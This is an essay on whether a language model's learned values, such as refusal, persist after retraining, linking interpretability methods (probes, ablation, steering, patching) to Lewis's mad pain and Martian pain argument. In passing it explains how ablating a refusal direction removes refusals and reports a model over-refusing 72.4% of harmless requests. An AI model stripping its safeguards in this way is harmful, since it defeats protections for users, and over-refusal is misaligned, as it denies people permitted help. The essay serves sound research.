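# When Is a Learned Value Still the Same Value? Internal Features and Causal Roles in Retrained Neural Networks

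## Two ways to say that a learned value is still there

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train these networks in stages, often continuing after a model already works as an assistant, to improve its code or correct an unwanted behaviour. During training, the model acquires dispositions that resemble values, such as declining to help build a weapon or leaning to one side of a moral question. A value here means a lasting disposition of a system to favour some outcomes or actions over others. It differs from a belief, since a model may classify a request as dangerous and help with it anyway.

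Further training can disturb such a disposition even when the training is unrelated to it. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) retrained two openly available chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, summaries of German texts and science questions, one task after another, in all six possible orders. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 5.8% of 240 harmful test requests before the retraining and to 33.5% afterwards, averaged over the six orders. It still gave no harmful answer to about two thirds of the requests, which leaves open whether it has the same value as before.

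A learned value can be said to survive retraining if the internal feature that carried it is still in the model. It can also be said to survive if something in the model still plays the same causal role as that feature, even if it looks different internally. The same model can meet one of these criteria and not the other.

### What retraining changes

A network's weights are the numbers, billions of them in current models, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through several dozen layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which in Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers long. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at one token, across layers, as the model's running state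 for that token. Each layer refines this state and can use the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. From the final state at the last token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Activations exist only during a run, while weights last from one conversation to the next, so a value has to be stored in the weights, as a standing tendency to produce certain activations and act on them.

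A model acts on what it represents through the readout, the later part of the computation that turns the representation into an answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a model as two lenses in series, one that encodes a text and one that reads out the encoding. Retraining can change either lens.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model requests paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for request $x$, training minimises

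$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Preference training works from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains on pairs, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

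$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the reference model.

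These later stages take far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 units of computation, while turning it into an assistant took 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the preference stage. That looks more like editing than rebuilding, though a small amount of further training can still change behaviour a great deal.

### Finding the feature

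The simplest way to find an internal feature is to take two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest and subtract the averages. For refusal, the sets are harmful requests $H$ and harmless ones $S$. With $\mathbf{x}(t)$ the activation for prompt $t$ at a chosen layer and token position,

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\mathbf{x}(t).$$

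The result is a direction, a vector in activation space whose strength in any activation tracks the property. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 112 prompts in each set, with layer 12 for Llama and layer 16 for Mistral. A direction is only as specific as the prompts used to find it. Harmful and harmless requests, for example, differ both in how dangerous they are and in whether the model refuses them, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites earlier work in which models encoded harm and refusal separately. A "refusal direction" may therefore represent something closer to a belief that the request is dangerous than to a disposition to decline it.

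Cosine similarity compares the direction before retraining, $\mathbf{r}_0$, with the direction after it, $\mathbf{r}_1$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_0,\mathbf{r}_1) = \frac{\mathbf{r}_0\cdot\mathbf{r}_1}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_0\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_1\rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The comparison is meaningful only when both vectors share a coordinate system, which is a fair assumption for a model and a retrained version of it but not for two models pretrained separately.

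A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It learns a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples and scores each activation $\mathbf{x}$ as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$. To test whether a feature has survived, a researcher can apply the old model's probe, unchanged, to the new model and measure its accuracy.

The cosine and the old probe can disagree. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a chat model, and a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. The old probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, was between 0.878 and 0.931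 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along $\mathbf{w}$, so changes at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$ do not affect it. Tsatsos calculated that if the turning were the only cause of loss, the old probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the available separation between the classes in the reasoning models, but they kept 88% to 98%.

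The choice of units also matters. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 throughout. It fell as low as 0.557 when the same activations were encoded with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits each activation into a long list of mostly inactive features. Whether a feature counts as "the same" therefore depends on which measure is used, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one.

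### Testing what the feature does

None of these measures shows that the model uses the feature. For that, researchers interfere with the activations and watch the output.

Ablation removes a direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the direction scaled to length one, every activation loses its component along it and keeps the rest:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

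If ablating a direction reduces refusals, the direction was helping to produce them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report the share of refusals removed, which is one minus the refusal rate after ablation divided by the rate before. For example, a drop from 90% to 30% removes two thirds of refusals. This share becomes unstable when the model rarely refuses before ablation.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a form of ablation to show that a probe can rely on largely different features from those that affect the model's answer. They took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B, split the activations into sparse features, and ranked the features by how much the probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top 200 of each ranking had only 22 features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high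 on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. A working probe is therefore evidence that information is present, but rather weak evidence that the information affects the model's output.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. With a refusal direction, a positive $\alpha$ should produce more refusals and a negative one more compliance. How far the answer moves depends on the readout. Laubrock puts it geometrically: what counts is the angle between the steering direction and the boundary at which the model's answer switches.

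Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If the state at one layer and token of the Eiffel Tower run, pasted into the Colosseum run, changes the completion from Rome to Paris, then that state was enough to carry the difference. With $m$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", the usual score is

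$$\Delta = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}},$$

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch carried over the whole difference.

The same method works between two versions of one model, so it is useful for studying retraining. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the tuned version of a small Llama model into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured the gap $\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$ between an answer people had preferred ($y^+$) and one they had rejected ($y^-$). Activations from the middle layers widened the gap most, though this result comes from only one pair of models.

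A successful patch does not prove that the state is the only cause, nor does a failed patch prove that it is irrelevant, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) adds that a transplanted state may be one the network would never produce by itself, or may activate a normally dormant pathway.

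### The two criteria

With these tools both answers to the opening question become exact enough to test.

Under the representational criterion, a value persists if the internal feature that carried it is still present and recognisably the same. In practice, this means the cosine between the old and new directions stays close to 1, or a probe trained on the old model keeps its accuracy on the new one.

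The causal-role criterion, which descends from functionalist theories of mind, holds that a value persists if some internal state is still produced by the same kinds of situation and still pushes choices the same way, whatever that state looks like. This asks for two measurements. Upstream, the state must rise on the prompts that used to raise it: on a request for a bomb recipe and not on one for soup. Downstream, changing the state by a given amount must change the choice by the same amount. If $m$ is the gap in log-probability between refusing and complying, and the state lies along $\mathbf{v}_0$ in the old model and along $\mathbf{v}_1$ in the new one, then for each strength $\alpha$

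$$m_1(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}_1)-m_1(\mathbf{h}) \;\approx\; m_0(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}_0)-m_0(\mathbf{h}).$$

The vectors $\mathbf{v}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_1$ may point in quite different directions. Activations also differ in size between models, so the strengths need a common scale. For example, Nguyen and colleagues divide the directions they compare by the average length of the activations at each layer. There is a separate dispute about how many of a state's further connections belong to its role.

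The causal-role criterion requires more than unchanged behaviour. A model that refuses everything it finds confusing might match the old refusal rate on harmful requests without having any internal state that responds to harm.

| | Role kept | Role changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature kept** | Both criteria: the value persists. | Disputed. Representational: it persists. Causal-role: it is gone. Example: the old direction still separates harmful from harmless requests, but the readout no longer turns it into refusal. |
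| **Feature changed** | Disputed. Representational: it is gone. Causal-role: it persists. Example: a new direction responds to harmful requests and produces the refusals. | Both criteria: the value is gone. |

"Kept" and "changed" are matters of degree, and neither cosine similarity nor steering effect has a natural cutoff between them. A value that has weakened by half does not fit clearly in either column.

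When a feature survives but loses its causal role, the causal-role criterion is the more plausible of the two, at least if a value is a disposition to favour something. A feature that no longer influences any choice does not dispose the network to favour anything. It may be easy to reconnect, which is a good reason to keep track of it when predicting the effects of a little more training, but that does not make it a value.

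The opposite case, where the causal role survives but the internal feature changes, is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, stress that systems can pursue the same goal through radically different internals, and that even a single system may contain several mechanisms for it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance. Those networks were trained separately, whereas a retrained model starts from its parent's weights and is much more likely to keep the old feature. Still, if different features can play the same role, a changed direction is weak evidence that the value is lost. Someone who identifies the value with its internal representation can reply that the new state has only passed the tests so far, and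 may behave differently from the old one on untested prompts.

The criteria also differ in how one could refute them. Once people agree on a measure, a low cosine counts directly against the representational claim. The causal-role claim is that *some* state fills the role, so even if ablating one candidate has no effect, a different direction, or the same direction at another layer, may fill it.

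### Why experiments use stand-ins

All of these methods need contrasting sets of prompts and an output that a judge can score hundreds of times. A broad value such as concern for other people provides neither, so most experiments use a stand-in, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic language, or showing a character trait. Refusal is the most popular because a classifier can label each reply as a refusal or not.

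Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, treat values as hidden positions that can be inferred from the stances a model takes. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to models at many points during post-training, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They define a model's value on a topic such as immigration as its average probability of taking each stance. Supervised fine-tuning shaped these values most, and its effect depended on the training data. A small Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 after fine-tuning on real chat logs. After fine-tuning on a synthetic set of instructions, it rose by only 0.01, and the probability of support rose instead. Standard preference training changed little afterwards, mostly because the preferred and rejected answers in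 common datasets express nearly the same values.

A stand-in such as a refusal count does not show why a model refused. Models refuse some requests for safety reasons and others because they do not know the answer, and the count combines the two. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), the internal states behind these two kinds of refusal were less alike, at every layer, than the states for matched control prompts. Overcaution can also raise the count. Before any retraining, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests therefore have to be reported separately.

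Behaviour also leaves the content of a value unclear. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that a mouse's run toward cheese does not show whether it wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. Better prompts can resolve some of these ambiguities. A test set that pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" can distinguish an aversion to harm from an aversion to alarming words. Other ambiguities are harder to resolve. A model that favours preventing harm and a model that favours obeying its developer's rule against harm will refuse the same requests, except where the rule forbids something harmless or allows something harmful.

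## The madman and the Martian: role and occupant in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this choice decades ago. Their standard example was pain, which some identified with a particular kind of brain state and others with whatever state plays pain's causal role. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), David Lewis used two imaginary people to try to accommodate both views.

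Lewis's madman feels pain, but its causes and effects are unusual. It comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach rather than from cuts, burns or pressure. It helps him concentrate on mathematics, and it makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers instead of groaning. He makes no effort to avoid it. Yet his brain is in the same state as ours when we hurt. Philosophers in this debate call that state the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find.

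The Martian reacts to injury as we do. If you pinch him, he cries out, pulls away and tries to make you stop. But he has no C-fibres. His mind is hydraulic, and the pinch inflates many small cavities in his feet.

Lewis thought the madman and the Martian could both be in pain. If so, two simple theories fail. The identity theory, which equates pain with C-fibre firing, implies that the Martian is not in pain. Plain functionalism, which equates being in pain with being in any state that has pain's usual causes and effects, implies that the madman is not. A retrained network resembles the madman if the old feature remains but no longer drives the same choices, and the Martian if a new feature now plays the old one's causal role.

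### Whose pain counts as normal

Lewis's solution separates a role from its occupant. The role of pain is the pattern of causes and effects that defines it, and the occupant is the internal state that fills that role. We use the role to identify which state pain is, but pain itself is the occupant, which in human beings is C-fibre firing. Lewis called this an identity theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes, although he also meant it to accommodate the functionalists' reasons.

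Other functionalists identify pain with the role, so being in pain means being in some state that fills it. On both views, you and the Martian are in pain. On the role view you share a state, while on the occupant view you are in different states, each of which happens to fill the role in its own species.

For Lewis, whether a state fills a role depends on what is normal in a population. Elliott quotes and examines Lewis's definition in *Of Mice and Madmen*. A state fills a role if, "with few exceptions", it has the right causes and effects whenever a member of the population is in it. Someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills pain's role in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire because he is human and C-fibre firing fills that role in humans, even though it does not have its usual causes and effects in him.

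Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the population. It might be us, since "pain" is our word. It should be one the individual belongs to, preferably one in which the individual is not exceptional, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. For an ordinary Martian, every consideration except that the word is ours favours choosing Martians, while for the madman, every consideration except that he is exceptional among human beings favours choosing human beings.

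A mad Martian is a harder test. The cavities in his feet inflate for strange reasons and with strange results. Lewis held that he is in pain too, because Martians are his own kind and a natural one. Counting considerations does not give that answer, because three populations each meet two of the four: Martians (he belongs to them, and they are a natural kind), human beings (the word "pain" is ours, and we are a natural kind), and mad Martians (he belongs to them, and is not exceptional among them). Lewis has to give extra weight to belonging to a natural kind, and he offered no rule for how much.

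The same reasoning covers beliefs and desires, which are closer to values than pain is. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, corrected his earlier suggestion that one could work out the mind of a man called Karl from facts about Karl alone. Karl might desire fame even if the best interpretation of those facts would not include that desire, as long as he is in the state that counts as desiring fame in human beings generally.

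This makes a person's mind depend on other people. Joseph Owens objected in 1986 that Mary, with no change in her body, would be in pain in one community and not in another, depending on which state filled the role of pain in her neighbours. Elliott replies that Lewis's population includes people at other times and in nearby possible worlds, so moving Mary between communities doesn't change whether she is in pain.

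A population that large brings a different problem, which Elliott illustrates with six mice. Each has five neurons, of type *a* or type *b*. One mouse has only *a* neurons, the next has a single *b*, and so on up to a mouse with only *b* neurons. Mice with mostly *a* neurons behave in one way and mice with mostly *b* neurons in another. The obvious grouping puts the mostly-*a* mice in one mental state and the mostly-*b* mice in the other. But if "few exceptions" allows one exception for each state, fifteen other groupings fit the definition equally well. One of them swaps the all-*b* mouse with a mostly-*a* mouse and treats both as mad. Every mouse is in the first state under some acceptable groupings and in the second under others, so the theory does not determine which state any mouse is in.

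Elliott considers two repairs. The first, preferring the grouping with the fewest exceptions, rules out madmen, because one can always redefine the state to exclude them. The second, preferring natural groupings, works better, since "mostly *a* neurons" is a natural type and the rival groupings are contrived. But it requires an account of what makes an internal state natural, and Elliott doubts that anyone has a good one.

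The causal-role criterion inherits this difficulty. It requires only that *some* internal state fill the role, and a network has thousands of activation values at every layer from which to build one. With enough freedom, a researcher could define a state that fits every request tested, for example by using one direction on some prompts and another on others. The criterion is too easy to satisfy without some limit that requires a natural occupant, such as restricting the search to one direction at one layer.

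### Many occupants for one role

The Martian is fiction, but Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that real animals raise the same problem for the identity theory. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain is one physical state, then all of them must share that state, and it must be present exactly when they are in pain. Their nervous systems differ a great deal, which makes this unlikely. Identity theorists also took the identity to hold by natural law, so it would have to cover any physically possible creature, including robots. And they meant it to cover every mental state, so a single counterexample would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in three lines:

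1. Distinct physical kinds can realize some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, which leaves critics to attack the premises or to limit what the conclusion means.

Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument from multiple realizability to whole sciences. Reducing psychology to physics would require laws that link each psychological kind to a physical kind. If pain has many realizers, the physical side of its law becomes a long list joined by "or", and such a list is very unlikely to be a kind that physicists recognise or to figure in any genuine law of physics. Fodor still held that every particular mental event is a physical event, and denied only that events of one mental kind must all be of one physical kind.

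Octopuses and robots differ from us in structure, whereas a retrained network is a later state of the same system. Philosophers have also argued that one system can realize the same mental kind through different physical states at different times, which John Bickle called multiple realizability "in a token system over times". Ronald Endicott supported this claim with evidence that human brains reorganize after injury, during development and as tasks change. Terence Horgan thought that a single person's brain might realize the same state in several ways even at one moment.

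Lewis had already offered a way to keep identities despite this. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" look inconsistent until one adds "this week" and "last week". In the same way, pain can be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim built on this idea with local reductions, which identify a mental state with a physical one only for creatures of a given structure. Kim accepted that creatures sharing the relevant structure would probably form a group narrower than a species. Identities that narrow could hold for one version of a network and fail for the next.

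Kim also raised an objection about evidence. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so findings about jadeite give no reason to expect the same of nephrite. If the realizers of pain differ as much as that, we can learn little about one from experiments on another. Likewise, when a new direction produces refusals after retraining, the results of steering and ablation experiments on the old direction do not automatically apply to it.

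Temperature suggests a partial reply. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid or a plasma it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature, yet the laws of thermodynamics hold in every case. Generalisations that follow from the role apply to every occupant, but others, such as those about how a substance melts, do not. Knowing that a new state fills the old role in a network therefore supports predictions about the choices that define the role, but gives much weaker support to predictions about, say, how well the new state would withstand another round of training.

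In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that it is harder than most philosophers have assumed to find evidence that the same mental kinds have many realizers. They require realizers to differ in how they do the job, not just in what they are made of. In one of Shapiro's examples, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they don't count as different realizers, but a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one do. Kim and Bickle add that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques, which would be surprising if the two species' brains processed vision in radically different ways. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that when a brain reorganises after damage, abilities often return in a degraded form, so it is unclear whether the substitute structure performs the same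 function.

This should make us cautious about calling a retrained network a Martian. In the models Tsatsos studied, the direction changed but the old probes still worked, which may be more like making the same corkscrew from aluminium instead of steel than like making a new kind of corkscrew. A changed vector shows a different occupant only if the network now does the job differently.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) bring artificial networks into the dispute. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had argued that neuroscientists define brain areas partly by function, so different species can share the same brain states after all. McGrath and Russin reply that if "brain area" is broad enough to include part of an artificial network, then brain areas are defined by function alone, and many physical systems can again realize the same state.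 They regard deep networks as the most plausible examples so far of other realizations of human capacities such as recognising speech, but leave open whether any particular network is one.

McGrath and Russin mainly argue against an inference made by some of Fodor's followers, that psychologists may ignore the brain because many physical systems can realize a mind. They accept that mental kinds are not physical kinds. Chess pieces can be wood, plastic or coconuts, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But someone working out the rules by watching would learn a lot from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row look alike. Internal features are clues of the same sort. Even if a value is a role, finding the old feature intact is evidence that the role is intact, and finding it gone is a reason to investigate further.

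### The same kind, or the same thing continuing

"The same value" can mean the same kind of value or the same particular value. The string "1 1 2" contains two kinds of numeral but three particular numerals. Likewise, if a developer copies a model onto a second computer, the two copies have values of the same kind, but each has its own, so erasing a value in one leaves the other's intact.

Both sides of the debate about pain were mostly concerned with kinds of state. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, says that part of pain's role is to let us recognise it when it recurs as "the same realizer of the same role". On this view, today's headache is the same kind of state as last week's, although last week's has ended. Lewis also says that "pain" could be used for a lasting disposition that only sometimes produces the feeling. A value is a disposition of that sort, and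 its occupant in a network is an arrangement in the weights.

Neither criterion, as researchers measure it, shows that such an arrangement has continued. Suppose one round of training destroys a model's refusal direction and a later round, on the original safety data, builds it again. The cosine similarity between the first and last directions could be close to 1, and steering could have the same effect in the first and last models. The last model has the same kind of feature in the same role, but the original feature did not survive. A researcher would have to test versions of the model saved between the two rounds to discover this.

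### The earlier network as the population

Lewis's theory can be turned into one about time by letting a network's earlier self stand in for the population. The rule would be that a network has a value now if it is in the state that filled the value's role before retraining. If $\text{Fills}_t(F,R)$ means that state $F$ fills role $R$ in the network at time $t$, the role view requires

$$\exists F\;\text{Fills}_t(F,R),$$

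while the earlier-self rule requires the presence at $t$ of the particular state $F_0$ for which $\text{Fills}_0(F_0,R)$ held.

A model's earlier version is a better reference than a group of sibling models. If the population were Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's six retrained versions of a model, whether one version still had its value could depend on what had happened to the other five, and Owens's objection would apply again.

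When retraining moves a value's causal role to a new state, the earlier-self rule counts the value as lost. This is hard to accept as a claim about kinds. Just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week, the state that fills the role can differ before and after retraining. The retrained model can then have the same kind of value, as the Martian can have pain. The rule is more reasonable as a claim about particulars, since the state that used to fill the role no longer does.

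When the role changes, the earlier-self rule counts the value as still present, but the comparison with the madman weakens. He counts as being in pain because C-fibre firing still plays its normal role in most people. In a permanently rewired network, the state played its normal role only in the past, and every run from now on is abnormal. A single abnormal run is a better parallel to the madman. Elliott describes George, a complete paralytic, who is in pain although the pain has none of its usual effects on his behaviour. A prompt that stops a model from refusing in one conversation may leave it in a similar condition. The state still arises, but something blocks the effect it has in nearly all other conversations. In such a case it makes sense to treat the current network's runs as the population and to say that the network still has the value.

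Elliott also distinguishes two generalisations that "normal" can cover. One is that people in pain usually show it, to which stoics are exceptions. The other is that people who show pain are usually in pain, to which good actors are exceptions. Both can also fail in a network. Its refusal state might rise without producing refusals, or most of its refusals might come from some other state, such as not knowing the answer. A thorough test of the role has to check both generalisations.

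**Both change slowly.** Suppose each round of retraining turns a direction by 30°, within the range Tsatsos measured. The cosine between each version and the next is 0.87. If the turns all lie in one plane, the direction after three rounds is perpendicular to the original (cosine 0). If each turn is toward a dimension orthogonal to all the earlier versions, the cosine with the original is still about 0.65. The role can also drift gradually. A steering effect that falls by a tenth each round is below half its original size after seven rounds.

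Each version then resembles the one before it, but the last might not resemble the first. Both verdicts can be right, because the state that began as refusal has continued without a break and has also become a different kind of state. Someone who wants to know whether last year's safety tests still apply should compare the current model with the one that was tested, even if the change between them was gradual.

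### A lucky replacement

The best argument for the representational criterion is that what researchers learned about a familiar feature still applies to untested prompts. Another argument appeals to content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round and follows only half of its turns. This person will reliably get lost but still has a map of Toronto. Perhaps a value can also survive misuse. However, Yetman's account covers representations of how the world is and sets aside those that direct action. Misusing a map leaves its content unchanged, but a value that starts to push choices the other way is no longer the same value.

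The case for the causal-role criterion starts from our use of values to explain and predict choices. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian wants can predict another 1, and the prediction holds for countless different sequences of nerve signals and muscle movements. An observer who tracked only those sequences would miss what they have in common. Values are useful in explanations for the same reason, because they predict choices across different internals. Philosophers disagree about how much internal structure a theory of desire must specify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain that dispositional theories require no particular internal structure, while representational theories do.

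But suppose that training on customer-service transcripts destroys the state behind a model's refusals and, by coincidence, creates another state that responds to the same requests and produces the same refusals. A pure role view awkwardly implies that the value has persisted, when it seems more accurate to say that the model lost one value and gained another just like it.

A defender of the role view can grant that the original value is gone and answer that a value of the same kind is enough, since the model refuses a request for a bomb recipe either way. This is a fair answer about the model's present behavior. But people also use claims of persistence to predict what the next round of training will do, and if the replacement plays the same role only by coincidence, we have no reason to expect that to happen again.

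The role view can answer the worry by requiring that the new state fill the role *because* the old one did. Some training methods make that likely. Direct preference optimisation, for example, keeps a model close to its earlier version, so the old dispositions help to shape whatever state produces the new answers. In other cases, a researcher could remove the old state from a copy of the model and then retrain the copy on the same data. If the new state still appears, the old state probably contributed little to it.

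## A small network in which feature and role can be separated exactly

Retraining a language model usually changes its features and their effects together, which makes it hard to tell what each change did by itself. In a network with only six weights, one can change either while keeping the other exactly the same.

The network chooses between options, each with a benefit and a cost. Written as (benefit, cost), option A is (3, 2) and option B is (1, 1). A hidden layer copies the two numbers, and a readout with weights (1, 0) multiplies the benefit by 1 and the cost by 0 and adds the results. A scores 3 and B scores 1, so the network picks A. In a very thin sense the network values benefit, since it always favours the option with more of it, whatever the cost.

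Rotating the hidden layer and its readout together by 90 degrees changes the hidden state for A to (−2, 3) and the one for B to (−1, 1). The readout becomes (0, 1), so the scores are still 3 and 1 and the network still picks A. Its choice between any other two options is also unchanged. But the direction for benefit has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. Someone who applied the old readout to the new states would get −2 for A and −1 for B, and would wrongly conclude that the network picks B.

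Next, we restore the original hidden layer and flip the readout to (−1, 0). The hidden states match the originals exactly, but the scores are −3 and −1, so the network picks B.

The value is lost in the turned network and intact in the flipped one under a representational criterion that compares directions. The causal-role criterion implies the opposite, and its test holds exactly in a network this small. Adding $\alpha$ to a hidden state along the benefit direction raises the score by $\alpha$ in the original and turned networks and lowers it by $\alpha$ in the flipped one. The flipped network is the stronger counterexample to the representational criterion. Like Lewis's madman, it has the familiar state with the wrong effects, since it always picks the less beneficial option.

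The turned network is less of a problem for the representational criterion, because a defender can say that the hidden layer holds the same information in the same arrangement and only the axes have moved. But the defender then needs a way to compare representations that doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

### How much freedom there is

The turn is one case of a general fact. Let $W_1$ be the weights of the hidden layer and $W_2$ those of the readout, so that the network's output for input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

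$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1).$$

The new hidden layer applies $Q$ to the old layer's output, and the new readout undoes it. $Q$ can rotate, stretch or skew the hidden layer. The network's outputs never change, so behaviour does not determine the representation. Steering experiments don't determine it either if the researcher also transforms the steering direction, because $W_2Q^{-1}(Q\mathbf{h}+\alpha Q\mathbf{v}) = W_2(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v})$ for every strength $\alpha$.

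*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every two-layer linear network that fits its training data as well as possible, and sorts these solutions into four types. The first type includes all of them, and the second requires only that the overall map from input to output be as small as possible. In both, the hidden states can take almost any form, and the paper gives an example in which they trace the outline of an elephant. The third type has the smallest hidden states and readout weights, taken together, and the fourth has the smallest weights overall. In these two types, the training data determine how similar the hidden states of any two inputs are, so the hidden states can differ between solutions only by a rotation or reflection of the whole layer.

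Two networks can compute the same function with unrelated hidden states, and a network can change its function by changing only its readout. This undermines some common ways of comparing networks. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's, the accuracy depended mainly on which types of solution they were comparing, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A decoder fitted to a network's initial hidden states also failed quickly once the network began to drift among equally good solutions. Tsatsos's old probes, by contrast, kept working on the retrained language models, so real retraining seems to produce only a small part of the changes that the algebra allows.

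Braun and colleagues then asked what could push a network toward the strict types. Noise in the inputs does not, because its effect on the error depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves alone. Nor does good performance on new data, which also depends only on the product. Noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected error over $P$ training inputs, collected in a matrix $X$, is

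$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $c$ does not depend on the noise. The error is smallest when the hidden states and the readout weights are both small.

To see why in the two-option network, suppose each readout weight picks up a small random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The hidden state multiplies these errors, so A's score has a variance of $(3^2+2^2)\sigma^2 = 13\sigma^2$. The variance is the same in the rotated network, because rotation preserves length. If cost is stretched tenfold inside the hidden layer, the choices stay the same, because the readout multiplies cost by zero, but A's hidden state becomes (3, 20) and the variance rises to $409\sigma^2$. A hidden layer that dropped cost would do best, with a variance of $9\sigma^2$. Weight noise therefore selects against stretching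 and irrelevant content, but not against rotation. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect, though they consider this a bias of those methods and not a general principle.

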